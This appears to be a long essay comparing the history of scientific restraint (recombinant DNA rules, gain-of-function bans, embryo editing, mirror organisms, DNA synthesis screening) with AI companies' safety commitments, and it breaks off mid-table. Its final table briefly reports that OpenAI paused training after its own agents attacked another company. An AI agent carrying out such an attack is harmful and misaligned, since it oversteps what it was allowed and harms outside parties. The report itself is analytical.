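The United States needed a new law to regulate companies' recombinant DNA work, and Congress never passed one. British ministers could use the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covered workplaces in general. Their officials' first definition of genetic manipulation was so broad that it arguably covered making yoghurt, and the final regulations did not take effect until 1 August 1978. Notification was voluntary until then, but by mid-February 1978 the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) had received 102 proposals from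 27 centres, including some industrial laboratories.

The regulations required scientists to notify GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, but not to follow GMAG's advice, so the containment requirements had weaker legal support than the duty to notify. Officials expected a court to hold it against anyone who ignored the advice and then had an accident. The Executive also had to inspect laboratories before they could begin work in the two highest containment categories, although in January 1979 it had only three specialist inspectors in the field.

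Companies feared that telling GMAG about their plans would invalidate patents or reveal secrets to competitors. GMAG was under pressure to satisfy them because multinational firms might take their research abroad. It let companies mark information as sensitive, and members with a conflicting interest then had to leave the discussion. The drug industry's association still complained that British workers would be at a "grave disadvantage". Shirley Williams, the education secretary, thought Britain had probably gone further than any other country in regulating private research in such a field.

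Alan Russell judges that the system worked fairly smoothly and put the country at no real disadvantage, and even its critics in industry acknowledged that GMAG replied quickly. This is reasonable evidence against step 4, because Britain regulated its companies while the United States let most of its companies comply voluntarily. But few proposals involved commercial secrets, and the industry had hardly any products yet. British ministers might have been less firm if a large export business had depended on their decision.

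### Scientists who took their experiments elsewhere

Some experiments did move abroad. In the Netherlands, trade unions and left-wing parties lobbied against the research, and the government ignored its own advisers and asked for "the greatest possible restraint". For a time, nearly all Dutch scientists in the field either used DNA isolated and purified elsewhere or went to work in foreign laboratories. The Dutch rules were probably still the toughest in the world in 1981, much to industry's annoyance, although by then seven Dutch laboratories were doing recombinant DNA research.

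France gained from being less strict. Its main research body drafted guidelines in December 1977 that required less containment than NIH did. The French authorities then let Lennart Philipson, a Swedish virologist, and Pierre Tiollais of the Pasteur Institute work with fragments of adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory. American scientists needed a P4 laboratory for such an experiment, and few had access to one.

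These cases support step 2 of the objection on a small scale, since Dutch restraint moved some of the work elsewhere instead of stopping it. However, the French experiment needed official approval and a laboratory with special airflow. France competed by requiring somewhat less containment than the United States did, which is much less alarming than requiring none.

### How the rules came to match

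By 1980 nearly all the countries in Alan Russell's survey had a national committee, and most had borrowed their rules from the United States, Britain or both. EMBO's advisory committee had recommended the American rules for the rest of Western Europe in February 1976. Later that year the European Science Foundation, which represents national research councils and academies, recommended the British code. The foundation warned against combining the two, partly because a country might pick the laxer requirement from each. Several countries combined them anyway. Australia took its physical containment rules from Britain and its biological containment rules from the United States, if anything choosing the more demanding part of each code.

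No treaty required this. It happened partly because the same people sat on many of the committees. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, attended the NIH meetings where the American rules were drafted, belonged to the European Science Foundation's committee and was secretary of COGENE, the International Council of Scientific Unions' committee on genetic experiments. This partly fits Grace's argument that countries can become cautious in similar ways without an explicit agreement, except that here they openly copied one another.

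In December 1978 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have required scientists in every member state to notify a national authority of their experiments and, for all but the low-risk ones, wait up to 90 days for permission. A House of Lords committee found this too restrictive for such a fast-moving field and preferred a non-binding recommendation. The member states adopted a recommendation in 1982.

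Countries did not always raise their standards when they copied each other's rules. Alan Russell found that differences between countries' rules tended to shrink, but often because the stricter countries relaxed theirs. Regulatory competition could explain this pattern, but so could a shared discovery that the research was safer than people had thought.

### The loosening of 1978 to 1982

According to the minutes of its first meeting, in February 1976, EMBO's committee regarded the draft NIH rules as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". Weissmann wrote to NIH a few days later that the evidence did not justify tightening them further. The journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence as a kind of "veto power", and people at the Cambridge hearings quoted his article to complain about foreign interference.

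The rules then loosened in stages:

1. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and judged that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not be turned into a cause of epidemics by adding DNA. That November EMBO's committee called for much lower containment, especially for work with K-12.
2. In December 1977 NIH held public hearings on revising its Guidelines. It already had the French draft, and Tooze presented EMBO's objections in person. *The New York Times* reported a British scientist's remark that Europeans were doing studies that the rules still prevented in America.
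3. In January 1978 virologists from the United States and six European countries met at Ascot in England. They concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. GMAG did not receive an official invitation.
4. In December 1978 NIH adopted the Ascot recommendations with a few changes. It also proposed that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, where previously scientists had needed to justify doing without.
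5. In January 1980 NIH allowed most experiments with K-12 at P1, the lowest level of containment, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the Guidelines altogether.
6. In 1982 NIH replaced its remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review. It rejected a proposal to make the Guidelines voluntary, so they still bound scientists with federal grants.

Britain moved in the same direction by a different method. In November 1978 GMAG published a scheme, devised by Sydney Brenner, for estimating each experiment's risk, numerically where possible, and setting containment to match. EMBO's committee advised other countries not to use it and endorsed the new American rules instead. It also opposed plans for special laws in West Germany and Denmark.

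By then the Heidelberg laboratory had lost part of its purpose. Visiting scientists crowded into its P3 rooms, but by November 1980 nobody had asked to do an experiment at P4.

### New evidence or foreign competition

Many biologists would say that they relaxed the rules because the dangers had turned out to be small. They could cite some experiments. In one sponsored by EMBO, scientists joined the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, to other DNA and tested whether the new molecules were infectious. All were less infectious than polyoma DNA by itself, most of them much less. The researchers worked in the high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, following a protocol that GMAG had approved.

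Susan Wright disagrees in *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history based on interviews and dozens of archives. She argues that scientists remained uncertain about the hazards throughout, so the evidence alone cannot explain what governments did. She gives more weight to the growing biotechnology industry, a general political turn against regulation, and fears about international competitiveness. On her account, the trade unionists on GMAG kept British policy different from American policy until about 1978, when the same pressures overcame their reservations.

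The order of events should help to show whether NIH relaxed its rules mainly because of new evidence or because of foreign competition. If evidence was the main cause, NIH is likely to have relaxed each rule after scientists tested the relevant hazard, whereas competition is likely to have led it to relax rules when foreign laboratories gained an advantage, whether or not anyone had learned more about the danger. Private papers are also useful, because officials may have written more frankly in them about which of the two concerned them.

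Some of the timing supports Wright. Before running any tests, EMBO's committee wanted to limit how strict the rules could be, and NIH relaxed its rules on viruses in December 1978, before the polyoma results appeared in 1979. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO intended the experiment partly to help reduce the restrictions. They also quote its committee's 1980 warning that stricter rules in Europe would put biologists there "at a disadvantage".

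But the specialists agreed about K-12 before NIH loosened its rules, and NIH loosened them most for that strain, which biologists understood best. The Ascot virologists had a serious argument even without new experiments, since a piece of a virus is unlikely to be more dangerous than the whole virus. And EMBO took a risk by sponsoring the polyoma experiment, because a bad result would have strengthened the case for strict rules.

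The EMBO papers are also mostly about scientists who feared falling behind other scientists. They support Wright's argument about international competition better than the argument about commercial pressure. The lobbying of GMAG by drug and chemical companies is better evidence of commercial pressure.

There is also some reason to distrust the scientific consensus, because the people who formed it wanted to do the research. COGENE helped organise a conference on the subject at Wye College in Kent in April 1979. Only three of the 143 participants were journalists, and several well-known critics were absent. Donna Haber, of a British trade union that represented laboratory staff, warned the meeting against dismantling the rules hastily and pointed out that "the work really hasn't been stopped".

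Most likely, new evidence made it reasonable to relax the rules, and competition made governments do so sooner and more thoroughly. This limits what we can learn from the episode about step 4. If the polyoma experiment had revealed a serious danger, governments would have had to choose between safety and keeping up with their rivals. They never faced that choice, so we do not know whether competition would have led them to loosen the rules on research that everyone knew to be dangerous.

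### The Soviet weapons programme

Officially, the Soviet Union behaved much like other countries. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and in 1980 the country was credited with six recombinant DNA laboratories, all working at fairly low containment. Alan Russell lists it among the few states whose guidelines had legal force, with inspectors who could stop the work. It had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons and came into force a month after Asilomar.

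In the 1970s the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and began using genetic engineering in it. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued the work after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

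So not every country kept to the spirit of Asilomar. The Soviet case is also good evidence for step 3 of the objection, at least where governments work in secret. The Convention did not provide for routine inspections, and weapons scientists, unlike academic biologists, did not need to publish.

The Soviet weapons programme is a less direct test of the recombinant DNA rules. The organisers of Asilomar had left weapons off the agenda, and the rules that followed dealt mainly with how to contain an experiment, whatever its purpose, so a weapons laboratory could have obeyed many of them. The main promise the Soviet government broke was the Biological Weapons Convention, which most biologists had no means of enforcing.

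Soviet cheating also did not lead other countries to abandon restraint. American and European civilian laboratories kept their rules until they concluded that the hazards were small, and the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, did not restart its programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because Western governments had suspicions but did not know the scale of the Soviet programme. They might have reacted differently if they had known, or if they had thought the programme would give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

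The Soviet case limits the precedent to open civilian research. Rival countries adopted similar rules for laboratories whose work other scientists could see, but neither those rules nor the treaty stopped the Soviet government from pursuing weapons it could hide.

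## Later attempts at restraint in biology

Asilomar is famous partly because it went well, so it may lead people to expect too much of restraint among scientists. It also left the hardest question open, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Biologists and governments have since tried to restrain at least four other kinds of work, some with dangers much harder to dismiss: making influenza viruses spread more easily, editing embryos that will become children, creating "mirror" organisms, and selling made-to-order DNA without checking who is buying it.

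### Influenza viruses that spread more easily

Virologists sometimes alter a virus so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new species. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that they hope this "gain-of-function" research will help them design vaccines and predict how viruses evolve. In late 2011 the public learned that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape, or that somebody might copy it on purpose.

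In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which they later extended to a year. Nobody is known to have broken it. But the pause probably set Fouchier and Kawaoka back less than the 1970s delay had set back Janet Mertz, because their groups had already finished the disputed experiments and both published them during 2012.

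The pause depended entirely on the researchers keeping their word. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked everyone already doing such work to pause voluntarily, regardless of who funded it. In December 2017 it lifted the funding pause and adopted a framework under which a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of each project before it could be funded. The first two projects known to have passed this review belonged to Kawaoka and Fouchier.

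Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, considers this kind of review a failure. He writes that review boards did not stop several American university laboratories from turning bird flu viruses into human ones. He blames scientists' dependence on one another, since a virologist who criticises a colleague's experiment may have their next grant application judged by that colleague. In the 1970s the same dependence probably discouraged cheating. It seems to protect whatever the field already believes, so it is useful for enforcing a norm but not for creating one that many colleagues oppose.

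Penalties also came slowly. In January 2025 the US health department barred EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, from federal funding for five years because it had failed to properly supervise and report on coronavirus research done in Wuhan several years earlier. EcoHealth denied wrongdoing.

#### The ban of 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, turned the suspension into a prohibition. The ban covers research that would make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, change which species it infects, or help it resist vaccines, drugs or detection, if the result could seriously harm society. It also covers the re-creation of extinct pathogens. A single independent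 body must review projects that might produce such results by accident, and the government can fund them only if that body concludes that they fall outside the ban.

NIH's director, in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* says the policy covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. If so, the US government banned funding for this work more than 14 years after the virologists first paused it.

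The policy has much stronger enforcement than its predecessors. Scientists must state in writing whether the ban covers their proposed research, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say it does not. Violators can lose their grants immediately and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, and agencies may treat one scientist's violation as the whole institution's. If audits always uncovered false statements, a one-in-four chance of an audit would deter anyone who stood to lose more than four times what the experiment was worth. Five years without federal money would close many university laboratories, so the penalty is probably large enough to deter them.

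The policy has little effect on a laboratory that needs no federal money, a gap that the NIH Guidelines also left in 1976. Universities that receive federal funding must report any privately funded research of this kind every year, but the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a further law.

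Scientists have mainly criticised the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the research safely. The new rules are more burdensome than those for recombinant DNA, so by Cook-Deegan's reasoning scientists are more likely to break them.

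Federal agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies have issued it and the review body is working.

This is fairly good evidence against step 4 of the competition objection, the claim that governments will not impose strict rules on their own side. The policy bars federal money for the research at home and abroad, although other countries remain free to pay for it. Trump, who rejected a slowdown in AI because "whoever wins AI wins", did not apply that reasoning to virology, probably because hardly anyone expects a country to gain wealth or power by being the first to make a more transmissible flu virus. Suspicion that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory had also made the research unpopular. Governments can evidently restrain their own scientists without waiting for rivals, at least when the research offers little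 advantage and voters are afraid of it.

### Children from edited embryos

Edits to an embryo, including mistakes, can pass to later generations. After new tools made editing much easier, a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two organisers of Asilomar, urged scientists in March 2015 not to attempt such edits in patients. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington, and its organising committee declared it "irresponsible" to proceed until the safety problems were resolved and there was both broad agreement in society and regulatory oversight.

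The committee could not punish anybody. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge describe arriving in Hong Kong for a second summit in November 2018 and learning that He Jiankui, an invited speaker, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had altered a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The organisers let him speak, in front of nearly 100 reporters and photographers. Baltimore then condemned the experiment, telling the audience, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

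The need to publish probably helped to keep biologists honest in 1974, but it did not deter He, who announced the births himself in online videos after a journalist exposed the trial. He seems to have expected admiration for being first. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and did not report him, which fits the record of the 1970s.

#### From statements to laws

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his colleagues. By then a third edited child had been born. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China thus punished a scientist who had put it ahead of everyone else, when a simple version of the competition objection implies it should have protected him.

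Scientists disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They wanted governments to promise publicly to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, following public notice and debate. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had still called clinical use irresponsible, but they thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. No international moratorium followed, though the organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, repeated that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

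Most of the binding restrictions were national laws. In 2020, Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had signed the 2019 call, and her colleagues published a survey of policies in 106 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed some exceptions. They found no prohibition in the other 31, but no country explicitly permitted it. In the United States, a clause that Congress first added to a spending bill in December 2015 prevents the drug regulator from considering any application for a trial. Unlike a condition on research grants, the clause also blocks privately funded trials.

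Apart from He's violation, the norm has held well. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get official approval. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts when they wrote, but they were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint" and pointed out that scientists cannot monitor the whole world. Parents at risk of passing on a serious disease can usually have their embryos tested instead, so there was little demand for editing.

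Investors have begun to test that explanation. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both said they would study safety first. Preventive reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, the kind of move we would expect from step 4. In May 2025 three organisations representing makers of gene and cell therapies responded by calling for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members treat patients without altering embryos, so a scandal over edited babies could harm their business, while a ban would cost them little.

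Russell gave his favourable verdict in 2019, before any of these companies existed. Three known births since 2015 is still a good record, but for most of that time hardly anyone stood to make money by breaking the norm.

### Mirror organisms

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. The immune system might fail to recognise it, and antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not work against it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

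No mirror organism exists. In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards making one. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a US National Science Foundation grant to research mirror cells, as the lawyer Rahul Matthan recounts in the Indian newspaper Mint. Supporters of the researchers' position have since met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and in Manchester, and planned another meeting in Singapore.

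For the first 19 months the restraint had no legal force. A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 then listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. Private and foreign laboratories are still free to try it. According to 虎嗅网, no government has passed a law against such research, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage.

Matthan thinks the restraint depended on five conditions that AI does not meet, but writes that it has held so far. No breach is known. But the *Science* article estimated that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so nobody has yet been able to commit the most serious breach. The researchers gave up a long-term goal and the grants that went with it. That is a real sacrifice, though not the same as holding back a finished product while a rival sells one.

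The restraint will become harder to keep as chemists get closer to making a mirror organism. The 2024 warning did not extend to making individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Each cell part that chemists learn to make in mirror form leaves less work for anyone who wants to build the whole organism. Drug companies will have reasons to make some of those parts, and a rule that mentions only complete organisms will not cover them.

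Of the four cases, mirror life is the furthest from a prisoner's dilemma. A country that released a mirror bacterium would endanger its own people, crops and soil along with everyone else's, and the first laboratory to make one would gain little except fame. So a party that believes the warning has reason to hold back whatever its rivals do. The case is therefore better evidence of how scientists come to agree that something is dangerous than of how rivals behave once a dangerous technology is also profitable.

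### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene usually orders it online, sending the sequence as text to a company that makes the DNA and mails it back. Since scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, biosecurity experts have worried that somebody could obtain a dangerous virus in a similar way. Of the four cases, this one most resembles the competition among AI developers, because rival companies are competing for paying customers with a product that already exists.

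Private organisations developed screening software for DNA synthesis companies in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common code. Members compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

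Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes the result as "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn a customer away, and that providers that skip it may win the order. His account matches step 2 of the competition objection almost exactly.

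#### Why companies would ask for a law

Companies have no obvious reason to want a rule that costs them all money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two suppliers would each earn 10 if neither screened. Screening costs 2, and a supplier that screens alone also loses orders worth 2 to its rival. If both screen, each earns 8, so on these figures they would be better off with no screening.

Now add the risk of an attack with synthetic DNA, which might bring lawsuits, panic and harsh emergency laws down on the whole industry. If this costs each supplier an expected 3 whenever at least one of them fails to screen, the payoffs become:

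| | B screens | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| A skips | 9, 3 | 7, 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both suppliers would gain from a rule that made them screen. If both are screening, an expected penalty above 1 is enough to stop either from cheating. A penalty above 4 would make screening worthwhile even for a supplier that expected its rival to cheat. A penalty between 1 and 4 produces an assurance game, in which the rule works only if each supplier trusts the other to obey. A common starting date and a public list of approved suppliers would help create that trust.

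Companies in this position would ask for a law, and they have. Gammack wants mandatory screening with audits and real consequences, and the largest American manufacturers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Gammack has a commercial interest in such a law, since his company already pays for screening and some of its rivals do not. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks, meaning that an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Established firms might, for example, welcome requirements that are expensive for newcomers. These interests are a reason to examine the details of a law closely, but they do not make Gammack's description of the market wrong.

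#### How well the voluntary code worked

The code has lasted, though not every company follows it. Many of the leading manufacturers have screened for well over a decade while competitors undercut them, which is more restraint than the table predicts. The manufacturers that screen may care about their reputations or about the danger itself, and screening may cost less than the invented numbers imply.

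It also left large gaps. A group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 suppliers it tested had shipped it fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The buyers belonged to a respected university, so some suppliers might have been more careful with a stranger. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

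Partial compliance with screening is less effective than partial compliance in many industries, because a customer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls such a gap a "loophole that defeats it for everyone". Screening by most companies still makes misuse harder, since an attacker has to find the exception without attracting attention. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave some doubt about which suppliers might let an order through.

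#### The US policy of November 2026

The US government was slow to give the code any force. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and, in 2024, a framework that told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screened, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. This requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, the executive order that suspended gain-of-function research also called for a revised framework with enforcement. The revision arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. A month earlier, suppliers were facing a new screening standard without the guidance the government had promised them, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

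The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter biosecurity. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the policy works. NIST, in the table below, is the US government's institute for technical standards.

| | Industry code | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that join | Buyers with federal research money | Buyers with federal life-science money, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
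| Who checks the screening | The companies | The companies, which vouch for themselves | NIST, which verifies the software and tests suppliers |
| Penalty | None in law | No enforcement of its own | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility, for buyers |

Approved suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines must not run any job that approved software has not cleared, apart from limited offline use. The government will phase in these rules by October 2027.

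Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of the report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide threshold. Gronvall points out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover the many synthesisers already in use. Monrad and colleagues say that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated further, and accept that screening could one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

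The largest gap is a familiar one, that companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. The preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, but the policy's penalties apply only to customers with federal grants.

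Closing this gap would take a law. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require every gene-synthesis company to screen its orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House also has a bipartisan bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to act during the current session, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support contrasts with 1977, when biologists lobbied against legislation, but it was easy to give because DNA manufacturers would bear most of the cost. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI was hoping for a law early in the next Congress.

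An American law would still not bind foreign suppliers that sell only to foreign customers. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, and customers could send their orders to whichever country has the loosest screening. Hopkins is more hopeful that screening could spread through trade without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. This seems plausible for large exporters, which would lose more by giving up the American market than by screening. But it would not reach small suppliers that never sell to the United States, and an attacker may need only one of them.

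## What AI researchers and companies have agreed to and kept

The DNA manufacturers' code has lasted since 2009, although screening costs its members money and loses them orders. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023. They have kept some, neglected others and formally withdrawn one of the most important.

### Two imitations of Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, executives and scholars at the Asilomar conference centre. They endorsed 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One principle is that teams should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety. Unlike the 1975 statement, the principles did not match precautions to particular experiments, and no funding agency made them a condition of its grants. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but it is hard to name a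 project that anyone stopped because of them.

The institute's open letter of March 2023 was more like the biologists' letter of 1974 because it specified what work should stop and for how long. It asked all AI laboratories to suspend training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), and critics replied that a pause would help whoever ignored it. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched his own AI company that July.

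The letters of 1974 and 2023 differed most in who signed them. Several members of Berg's committee were doing the experiments or planning to, so their signatures alone stopped some of the work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 letter, which affected what people discussed much more than what companies did. It helped make a pause a familiar idea, and *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* treats it as the forerunner of Anthropic's own proposal three years later.

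### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments that they had negotiated with the White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

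To find out what followed, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on the behaviour they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only 52%. (Wang and colleagues give 54% in the published version.) On the security of model weights the average was 17%, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

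The low score for security may exaggerate how much companies neglected it. A company that guarded its weights carefully but published nothing about how, since the details could help a thief, would lose points under the rubric. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check whether companies kept their commitments than that companies ignored them. That still gives some support to step 3 of the competition objection, the claim that nobody can verify an agreement.

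At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies stating which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen have published one. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out later in 2024 that no binding rule in the United States would make companies follow their policies. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy. Competition makes the promise to stop harder to keep, and the best evidence about that promise comes from Anthropic.

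### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), the biosafety standards of American laboratories inspired the policy, so it is distantly related to the containment levels for recombinant DNA. A second-level model can explain how to make a biological weapon, but only unreliably or in no more detail than an internet search. A third-level model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Anthropic had to add safeguards for a third-level model, or weaken the model or postpone its release if it could not add them immediately.

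Anthropic kept to the policy under pressure in February 2025. Members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway, a decision he called "painful". After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it only a few days late.

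A year later Anthropic gave up the strongest part of the policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 applies the reasoning of step 2, since Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

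This decision supports the objection more clearly than any other by an AI company. Anthropic had written the promise itself and built much of its reputation on caution, so few companies had more reason to keep it. The exception for a significant lead also fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions without losing the race.

But the change is evidence only about companies that act alone. A rule that bound Anthropic's rivals would remove the reason for the exception, and Anthropic soon sought something similar. In June 2026 it said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It compared the idea with nuclear arms control but admitted that "training runs are far easier to conceal". That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies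 acting alone, must set the rules.

Anthropic's pledge to slow down in June applied only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it a pledge "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". We would expect a conditional pledge from a company in an assurance game, but a company that would rather race could also make one at little risk if it expected its rivals to refuse.

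OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, objects that the charter doesn't define "safety-conscious" or "close". That would make it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

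### Restraint without an agreement

Most of the evidence against the objection dates from the second half of 2026. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The signatories did not refuse any work, so signing required little of them. Still, employees of competing companies said they wanted to slow down together, which resembles an assurance game more than a prisoner's dilemma.

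The companies then took several steps that did cost them something. Each company decided for itself, without a contract or a law.

| Action in 2026 | What prompted it | Cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August and September | An attack by its own agents on another company, then further incidents | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | Very little |
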